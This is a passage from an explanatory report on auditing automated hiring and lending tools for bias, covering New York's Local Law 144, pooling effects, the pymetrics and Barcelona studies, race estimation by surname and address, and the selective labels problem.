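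Auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader categories. In the department's sample audit, women's impact ratio is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789.

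That figure also illustrates the problem with small numbers. The imaginary tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Compared with white men, the most selected category, their z is about 0.9. Black men have a slightly higher ratio, 0.806, but there are 226 of them, so their z is about 2.5. The four-fifths rule would flag the gap for Native American or Alaska Native women, which chance could easily explain, but not the gap for Black men, which is harder to attribute to chance. With 13 comparisons in the table, though, even a z of 2.5 is not conclusive. The city does not require auditors to report z, but they must publish the number of applicants in each category, so readers can calculate z themselves.

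#### Historical and test data

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning results from the tool's actual use on applicants or employees. An employer may rely on data from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from.

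The department has not set a specific standard for statistical significance or any requirements for test data, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It also forbids auditors to infer people's sex or race from other information, although Lam and colleagues report that city officials indicated this might be acceptable for test data. Two auditors could follow the rules and build very different samples. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect that the data in some published audits did not come from New York, based on the populations they include. They recommend requiring local data from the previous twelve months.

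#### Groups and characteristics left out

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish this exception because it lets auditors omit some of the groups most exposed to bias. Native American people and Pacific Islanders fall below 2% of New York's population, as does the combined category of women of two or more races.

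The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a ratio based on a handful of people means little, but the 2% limit serves it poorly. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable result. One of the department's examples has only 168 applicants, so the auditor may not exclude a category of four Pacific Islander men. That category ties for the highest rate in the table, so everyone else's ratio is calculated against its rate. A minimum number of people would work better than a minimum share. The damage is limited because the auditor must still publish an excluded group's size and rate, so readers can work out its impact ratio.

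Local Law 144 does not require figures for age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, and readers cannot work them out from the figures it does require. A tool that rejected nearly everyone over 40 could have perfect impact ratios in a New York audit. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's tools disproportionately screen out applicants over 40, and such an audit would not reveal that kind of disparity.

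The categories come from the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report their workers' race and sex. The EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form in July, and Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commissioners have now voted 2–1 to end the collection. The city defines its categories as those employers must report on the form, so it may need to write its own list.

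The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. The formula for the impact ratio is less likely to be affected because New York has written it into its own rule.

#### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The department confirms in its answers that the law does not require employers to act on an audit result, though other discrimination laws still apply. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 for Black applicants may publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The BNH.AI auditors call it a disclosure law and expect pressure to come from people who read the published tables. They suggest that some employers may choose to publish an explanation alongside a poor result.

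Because the audit has no pass mark, it avoids giving the four-fifths rule more authority than the rule deserves, and its effect depends on whether regulators, applicants or journalists act on the figures.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge that the law's measure, the impact ratio, has a practical advantage. It requires only outcomes and group labels. Comparing a tool's mistakes between groups would require knowing who was actually suitable, which an employer rarely learns about people it rejected.

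### Scores and the problem with the median

Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, New York's auditors must find the median, the score that divides all applicants into a higher and a lower half. They then calculate each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median, and divide it by the highest category's rate to get the impact ratio. In the department's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so women's impact ratio is 0.82.

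This works well if the employer takes roughly the top half of applicants. It can fail badly if the employer takes fewer. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women as follows:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 to 79 | 30 | 45 |
| 20 to 49 | 30 | 45 |
| 0 to 19 | 20 | 5 |

Fifty men and fifty women score in the upper half, so the impact ratio at the median is 1.00. But an employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 80 sees 20 men and 5 women, a ratio of 0.25. If it rejects only those who score below 20, it keeps 95% of the women and 80% of the men, so men are the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.84.

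Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *Local Law 144*, using several artificial examples and one set of real data. They work at Holistic AI, an audit firm. Comments on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page show that the firm warned the city about the problem before the city adopted the rule. The real data came from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. The researchers had the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates.

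For each model, they compared the impact ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's real cut-off, once by sex and once by ethnicity. In four of these twenty comparisons, some group fell below 0.8 by one method but not the other. In three of the four, the low ratio appeared only at the real cut-off. Under one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off. The city's first draft of the rule compared average scores, which understated the disparity in all four cases.

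The methods agreed in the other sixteen comparisons, so the median has some use. But agreement was more likely because this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. The median may be less reliable for an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants.

Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They also suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two groups' score distributions and checks whether chance could explain it. These measures catch differences that the median misses, but an average can still hide a severe disparity at the cut-off an employer uses. If that cut-off is fixed, Filippi and colleagues prefer the ordinary impact ratio there. If recruiters instead read down a ranked list until they have enough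 candidates, the auditor also needs to know how far they usually get.

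## Hiring: which decisions are counted together

An auditor who knows the exact cut-off must still choose which decisions to count in the same table. Suppose one vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and an office job, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each.

| Job | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for women |
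| Office | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for men |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Chance would rarely produce gaps this large (z is about 2.8 in each job), so both jobs almost certainly have a real disparity. An auditor who counts all 400 decisions together would correctly find that the tool recommends as many women as men overall, but would miss both disparities, including the one against women who applied for the warehouse job.

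The unit of analysis is what statisticians count and compare. In hiring, it could be a single vacancy, all of an employer's vacancies, or all the hiring decisions a vendor's customers made in a year.

### How pooling can create or reverse a gap

Pooling can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist in any individual job. Suppose the tool recommends 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants, regardless of sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the warehouse, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the office, the tool recommends 52 of the 100 men and 28 of the 100 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54 only because most men applied to the warehouse and most women applied to the office.

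If the tool slightly favours women in both jobs, recommending 65% of female warehouse applicants and 25% of female office applicants, the women's pooled rate is still only 33%, far below the men's 52%. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also hide bias against women. If most women apply for jobs where the tool recommends nearly everyone, their pooled rate can match or beat the men's even if the tool favours men in every job.

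A selection rate is easiest to interpret when all the applicants being compared wanted the same job and faced the same rule. This is usually true of applicants for a single vacancy, but not of applicants pooled across all of a vendor's customers.

### What pooling hid at pymetrics

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask for confidential company information to be removed before publication but could not veto the findings.

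Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates pooled across the company's customers, and no group fell below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The team then tested each position separately for adverse impact.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications going to those positions |
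|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so the 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of 772 positions, not of 1,746. Black applicants sent a disproportionate number of their applications, about 40,000, to those 82 positions. If the models had recommended them there at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

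Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a press summary by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to an affected position. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and 30.7% is the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, comparing the result to a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs. Those two gaps cancel out, as in the table at the start of this section. The pymetrics figures look more like dilution, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after correction, and the pooled rates still differ by almost six percentage points. Many positions with small gaps or none seem to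 have pulled the average above 0.8.

Most of the adverse impact still did not show up when positions were grouped by occupation. In computer and mathematical jobs, Black applicants had an overall impact ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact against them.

The disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven models and confirmed that each was trained with a constraint against adverse impact. One possible reason the constraint was not enough is that later job applicants differed from the people in the training data.

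#### False alarms and missing data

To limit false alarms across hundreds of tests, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The steps are:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests.
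3. Find the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit.
4. Flag that position and every position ranked before it.

Suppose an auditor tests ten positions and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.045, with the other four above 0.1. Without a correction, the auditor would flag six positions. The correction compares those six p-values, in order, with limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so the auditor flags only the first four.

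The method aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the flagged results, which would be about four of the 82 positions. A false alarm is a flagged position with no underlying gap. Some of the others may have a real gap that is too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The researchers point out that the uncorrected 17.6% may still matter in law, because an agency investigating one employer is not testing hundreds of positions at once.

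The figures for combinations of race and sex need more caution. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with 25.9% for all Black applicants. Part of the difference may be artificial, because the highest selection rate is more likely to be due to chance when the groups are smaller.

Missing data are a bigger problem, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups and the researchers did not try to estimate the missing answers. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so data may be missing for every applicant to some employers. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total harm, because people who did not report their race also applied to the affected positions and because positions with too few answers could not be tested. This is a good argument that more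 people were affected, but it does not show that 10.6% is too low as a share of positions, since the untested positions could have been better or worse than the rest.

The study applies an American standard to international data. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Many of these positions would therefore fall outside Title VII regardless of their impact ratios.

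The researchers also had no measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted good work, so they could not judge whether an employer could justify a disparity or had a less discriminatory alternative. They did not see who was hired. Some employers received the results in three or five tiers instead of as a yes or no, and may have used them differently. Other vendors' tools, especially those that read CVs, may behave differently.

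### Rules that allow pooled audits

New York City allows the kind of pooling that hid these disparities. In the worked example in the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, an employer wants to screen CVs for one job posting. Its vendor gives an auditor records from several employers, and the auditor combines them into a single set of figures for 2,571 people.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its guidance that these employers need not have used the tool for the same type of position. It also sets no minimum amount of data that each employer must contribute, so an employer with 50 applicants could rely on an audit covering 100,000, even though its own results would barely affect the figures.

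The city treats its requirements as a minimum, so auditors may add results for each position. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors always measure adverse impact this way.

The federal Uniform Guidelines begin with a narrower unit. The test is whether "the total selection process for a job" has an adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may also consider results from a longer period, or from elsewhere if employers used the procedure in the same manner and in similar circumstances. New York does not require such similarity.

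#### The case for pooling

The best argument for pooling is that single positions often have too few applicants to test. Even in the pymetrics data, an average position had only about 90 applications from people who reported being Black and 365 from people who reported being white. With those numbers, if the true impact ratio were 0.8, the z-test would detect a significant gap only about half the time. Many employers have far fewer applicants, so auditing each vacancy separately would give them many inconclusive results, and a vendor could truthfully say it had found no significant disparity in any of them.

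Pooling is also reasonable when several employers use the same model with the same cut-off for the same kind of job. The auditor then measures one rule with more data, although applicants may still differ between employers.

Small samples do not justify merging everything, however. An auditor can first combine several years of data for the same position, then add closely similar positions. The remaining data can go into a stratified comparison, in which the auditor measures the gap between groups within each job and averages the gaps, giving more weight to jobs with many applicants from both groups. In the example where women did slightly better in both jobs, this method puts women five percentage points ahead, while pooling puts them 19 points behind.

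Stratifying does not help with opposite gaps like those in the first table, because they cancel out whenever the auditor averages them, so the auditor still has to report separate results for any position large enough to support them.

### Gaps inside one agency in Barcelona

Pooling can also hide disparities within a single organisation. For *Applied and Filtered*, Gemma Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, dated September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different when she divided them by pay and working hours.

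| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in shortlists for low-paid and part-time work, but worse in shortlists for better-paid and full-time work. The gap was also wide among candidates aged 46 to 55, where 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women reached a shortlist.

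Galdón-Clavell runs the auditing firm Eticas.ai, and the audit followed the firm's own method. One of her main recommendations is continuous monitoring of hiring systems, with support from independent evaluators. Her firm could benefit if agencies took that advice, so it matters whether the disparities might result from searching through many subgroups.

She compared men and women across 20 sectors, three salary bands, two types of contract and four age groups, and also compared the salaries of their matched vacancies within each sector. That makes about 50 tests at the 5% level, and she describes no correction for multiple testing. Two or three would be significant by chance even if the agency treated everyone alike. The simplest strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.001. The results for mid-salary and full-time vacancies remain significant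 because both have p-values below 0.001. The result for women aged 46 to 55 deserves less confidence because she gives no p-value for it.

The uncertainty is probably greater than these p-values indicate. The tests treat every record as independent, but the same candidate can appear in many records, and one analyst's habits can affect thousands of them. A ratio of 0.786 is also too close to 0.8 to be much evidence of which side of 0.8 the long-run figure falls on.

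Each salary band is itself a pool of vacancies from many sectors. If the agency more often matched women to vacancies with strong competition, a band could show a gap even if every individual shortlist was fair. A band could also hide larger gaps, some favouring men and others favouring women. The bands do not seem to cover all the records. Men reached a shortlist 11.9% of the time overall but less than 9.5% of the time in every band, which is possible only if the bands leave out many records with higher shortlisting rates.

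Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts chose the matches. But the data contained nothing about skills, qualifications or work experience, so she could not check whether the men and women in each comparison were equally suitable. She accepts that the audit cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the search platform and the analysts on the gaps. The evidence is still strong enough to justify investigating shortlists for better-paid jobs.

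The records omit some possible causes. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but were absent from the data, perhaps because someone had removed them when preparing it. An impact ratio cannot reveal an exclusion like this, because a group with no records has no selection rate.

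Galdón-Clavell believes that an audit under New York's Local Law 144 would have cleared the agency, but the law might not have required an audit. According to the city's guidance, the law does not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a bank of CVs from people who have not applied for a specific position, and much of the agency's work seems to be of this kind.

### How small gaps build up over stages

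The Barcelona figures also show that the result depends on which stages of hiring the auditor counts. Women were behind at the shortlist but close to parity among the people hired. Gaps that look acceptable at each stage can also add up to a serious one.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs with a three-stage hiring process, and half of the remaining men and 45% of the remaining women pass each stage.

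| After | Men remaining | Women remaining | Cumulative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Online test | 250 | 203 | 0.81 |
| Interview | 125 | 91 | 0.73 |

If the ratio between two groups' selection rates is 0.9 at each of three hiring stages, every stage is above the four-fifths line, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below it. If a different vendor supplies the tool for each stage, every vendor can publish an audit showing a ratio above the line.

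The Uniform Guidelines start with the "bottom line", the result of the whole process for a job. If that result shows adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each stage; otherwise, the agencies will usually not ask about the stages. This approach catches the gap in the table, but it would normally miss a biased stage that a later one offsets. Under Connecticut v. Teal, applicants who fail at the biased stage can still sue, so an auditor needs the ratio for each stage as well as for the whole process.

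A Local Law 144 audit covers only the automated tool, so it may reveal a biased stage but will not show how the gaps accumulate across stages. Calculating the cumulative ratio requires records of each person's progress through the process. The Barcelona agency could not produce these records for its searches because it did not record which candidates the platform left out of the results.

### The same person at many employers

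Job applicants usually try several employers, but an audit of a single position doesn't show what happens to them across all their applications. Suppose 100 people each apply to ten employers, and every employer rejects 40 of them. If the decisions are independent, almost certainly no one is rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model with the same cut-off, all ten reject the same 40 people. The selection rates are the same in both cases, and so are the impact ratios if men and women are selected at equal rates.

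Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern, which they call systemic rejection. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or about 21 people, received no recommendations.

They compared these rates with a baseline that assumes the decisions are independent. If Ana applied to positions X, Y and Z, the baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so as a rough guide, four independent decisions would all go against someone about 3% of the time, and ten would do so less than once in 5,000 times. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead of the average. The observed rates were significantly above the baseline for every number of applications.

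Part of the explanation is that twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. If someone played badly in January, those results would count in their applications to other employers until December. The researchers also found 42 models that different companies shared. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model, using the same stored results, would get the same score from both, though few people in the data were in this position.

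But if some applicants are weaker than others, employers with no vendor in common would also tend to reject the same people more often than independent decisions would predict. The researchers had no measure of applicant quality to adjust for this, so they compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious CVs to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would predict, which the researchers take as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from the shared vendor.

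The comparison cannot show how much of the excess at pymetrics comes from the shared games and models and how much from the applicants. The economists designed the CVs to be about equally appealing to each employer, which largely removed the differences in quality that would make separate employers agree about real applicants.

The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939 people. Each person received a recommendation from at least 52 models, which is evidence against the strongest version of the "algorithmic blackball" that Fortune (2026) sees in the study's finding.

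People don't apply to all 495 jobs, so the team also simulated a more realistic search, in which each person applied only to positions connected to their real choices through other people's applications. On average, an applicant had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of being rejected by all of them fell below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have led to a recruiter considering them.

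Discrimination law offers little help to people who are repeatedly rejected in this way, since they may have no protected characteristic in common. Regulators would also struggle to notice the pattern, because an employer's records show only its own decisions. The vendor may be the only organisation that can track an applicant across employers, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data.

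## Lending: unknown group membership and unseen repayment

Most pymetrics applicants did not report their race. American lenders usually do not have this information either, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B generally forbid them to ask for it. The ban keeps race out of the files lenders use to make decisions, but it also prevents anyone from directly comparing approval rates by race for car loans or credit cards. Mortgages are the main exception, since federal law requires lenders to record and report applicants' race.

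Lenders also have no repayment data for the applicants they reject, so they never find out which rejections were mistakes.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Auditors usually fill the first gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group:

$$p_r=\frac{s_r\,a_r}{\sum_k s_k\,a_k}$$

Here p is the probability that the applicant belongs to group r, s is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that group, and a is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in the applicant's area. Both shares come from the census. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so the probabilities total 100%.

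The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) works through the example of an applicant named Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
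| All others | 2.88% | varies | 0.49% | 6.02% |

The surname alone gives a 22% probability that Smith is Black. California has a smaller share of the country's Black population than of its total population, so the address lowers the estimate to 17%. In practice the CFPB used much smaller areas, usually of a few hundred to a few thousand people, which can change the estimate far more. If Smith's neighbourhood had ten times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the probability would rise to about 75%.

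The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a name and live near each other break this assumption.

The CFPB tested the method on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. It first dropped 12% of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. When a randomly chosen Black applicant from the rest was compared with a randomly chosen applicant of another race, the method gave the Black applicant a higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The method was close to useless for American Indian and multiracial applicants.

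Even when the probabilities rank people well, turning them into labels can introduce errors. Some auditors count people as members of a group only if their probability of belonging to it is at least 80%. In the CFPB's data, only 39% of applicants who reported being Black met that threshold.

### How the errors distort a measured gap

These errors tend to follow neighbourhood and income, which also affect who gets a loan, so they matter more than random errors would. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with an imaginary lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. Group A makes up 70 of the 100 applicants from the rich neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 from the poor one, and the rest belong to group B. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who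 assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood would count all the approvals as group A's and all the rejections as group B's, and report a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by their probabilities instead. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in that group's approval rate and 0.3 in the other's:

$$\hat\mu_r=\frac{\sum_i p_{ir}\,y_i}{\sum_i p_{ir}}$$

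Here p is person i's probability of belonging to group r, and y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. For the imaginary lender, this gives the correct gap of 40 points, because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. It fails when they don't. Suppose the lender also favours group A within each neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | Group A approved | Group B approved | Everyone approved |
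|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 74 of 100 |
| Poor | 12 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 26 of 100 |
| Both | 68% | 32% | 50% |

The true gap is now 36 points. Assigning everyone to the larger local group gives an estimate of 48 points, and weighting gives 19. The auditor sees only the totals in the last column and the make-up of each neighbourhood, which are consistent with anything from a 12-point gap in favour of group B to a 92-point gap against it. Later work by Kallus and others, summarised in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), established that, in general, estimated race yields only a range of possible disparities without further assumptions.

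Chen and colleagues found the same two errors in about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They knew each applicant's reported race but estimated it from location alone, since the public data omit names. Assigning labels exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability needed for a label from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and left 63% of applicants without a label.

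The CFPB used BISG in a 2013 case that cost the car lender Ally Bank $98 million, and critics argued that the method had inflated the disparity. More recently, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by 43%, an error that can favour lenders in enforcement. They estimate that if regulators used self-identified race instead, lending to Black borrowers would increase but also shift towards affluent areas, because BISG's errors are related to income.

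Estimating race can overstate one group difference and understate another in the same dataset. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to typical car insurance premiums for their postal code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' using reported race and $3.42 higher using estimated race. For Hispanic voters, the difference was $3.55 using reported race and $3.32 using estimated race. Mislabelling by itself shrinks the measured differences, since each estimated group contains members of the others. But the people the method labelled as Black also lived disproportionately in expensive areas, which raised their average premium.

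#### Corrections that need another assumption

A regression can correct for the mixing by treating each person's probabilities as known proportions. In the table above, it would solve 0.7A + 0.3B = 74% and 0.3A + 0.7B = 26% for the approval rates A and B. This gives a gap of 120 points, which is impossible. The method fails because it assumes that address affects approval only through race, but in the example living in the rich neighbourhood raises everyone's chance of approval.

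Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, therefore drop the address and use only the surname and the racial make-up of applicants at each income level. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the impact ratio for Black applicants was 2.2 percentage points with this method and 10.6 with ordinary weighting. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer work at Stratyfy, which sells lending software. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), a related method removed about 80% of the bias on North Carolina voter records.

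Both corrections assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race. This assumption is more plausible for surnames than for addresses, but it could fail if some surnames are more common among recent immigrants with short credit histories. An auditor should report the gap under several methods and be suspicious of any finding that depends on a single method.

### Europe's permission to use real data

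The alternative to better estimates is to let auditors use people's actual ethnicity. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special category" data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally gave an exception for bias detection only to providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that score individuals' credit. In July 2026 the EU extended the exception to AI systems and models more widely, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes.

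Companies may use the exception only where strictly necessary. They must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. If they do use sensitive data, they must replace names with codes, control access, restrict sharing and delete the data promptly.

The privacy objection to collecting ethnicity data is that a lender can't leak or misuse data it doesn't hold. Safeguards work only if the lender follows them, and customers can't easily check whether it does. Once the records exist, future managers or governments may also find other uses for them.

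The counterargument is that not knowing applicants' ethnicity does not protect them from a model that already uses proxies for it, and prevents anyone from measuring the harm. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information indirectly revealing a sensitive characteristic can count as special category data, so a lender that estimates ethnicity from names may take on the same legal duties as one that collects it directly, but with less accurate data.

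The reply is convincing for a one-off audit with strict access limits, but less so for a permanent database. An outside body could reduce the risk by holding the ethnicity records and giving the lender only approval rates. Some of the safeguards also have drawbacks. Synthetic applicants can show how a model reacts to particular inputs, but not how real applicants fared, and deleting data promptly makes it harder for a second auditor to check the first audit.

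Orrick notes that the change creates no duty to look for bias. The change also can't make customers disclose their ethnicity, so lenders that ask may still lack this information for many of them.

### Why nobody can count the wrongful rejections

Suppose an auditor does know everyone's group, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 665 | 475 |
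| Approved and defaulted | 35 | 25 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | ? | ? |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | ? | ? |
| Total rejected | 300 | 500 |

The impact ratio is 50% ÷ 70%, or about 0.71. The lender replies that its decisions are accurate because 5% of approved borrowers in each group default. To test that defence properly, the auditor would want to know what share of the people who would have repaid were rejected. The denominator of that share includes rejected applicants who would have repaid, and their number is unknown.

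If 10% of group A's rejected applicants and 60% of group B's would have repaid, the lender turned away 4% of all group A applicants who would have repaid and 39% of those in group B. If the two repayment rates are swapped, the figures are 21% for group A and 10% for group B. The visible records are identical in both cases. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision being audited determines which outcomes anyone sees. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that this problem makes ordinary measures of accuracy unreliable once a model is in use. The outcomes that lenders do see can also take years to arrive.

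#### Reject inference

Lenders have long used a family of methods called reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. The simplest version trains a model on approved borrowers and applies it to rejected applicants. This works tolerably if, among applicants with similar records, the lender approved some and rejected others for reasons unrelated to risk. It fails if a loan officer rejected people because of something that isn't in the data, since they may have been riskier than approved borrowers with similar records. And if the lender rejected everyone with a score below 600, it has no repayment data for applicants in that range.

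Some lenders instead check credit records to see whether rejected applicants repaid a similar loan from another lender. These records show real outcomes, but only for applicants who got such a loan, perhaps at a different interest rate.

#### Randomised approvals

A lender can avoid these assumptions by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. Suppose it lends to one in ten of them, 30 people in group A and 50 in group B, and 3 people in group A and 30 in group B repay. The best estimate is that 10% of group A's rejected applicants and 60% of group B's would have repaid. With only 50 loans, the 95% confidence interval for group B runs from about 46% to 74%. The share of group B's good borrowers who were wrongly turned away is then between 33% and 44%, still far above any plausible figure for group A.

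The randomised approvals lead to 47 defaults on 80 loans. The lender loses money, and the defaulters end up with damaged credit records. The lender could reduce both harms by making the loans small. It could also sample only people just below the cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about those far below it. Randomised approvals make most sense for a large lender, which can spread the losses over many loans and use the results to improve its model as well as to audit it.

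### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a disparity can look for a less discriminatory alternative. It has a fair chance of finding one because many different models can predict repayment about equally well. Retraining a model on a slightly different sample of the same data may barely change its overall accuracy, yet change who is approved and the size of the gap between groups.

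For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders search for fairer models. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove each input in turn, retrain the model without it, and record the change in accuracy and disparity. The method needs few resources, but it can miss pairs of inputs that carry the same information. If a model uses both a borrower's college and the college's average test score, removing just one may change nothing. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance.

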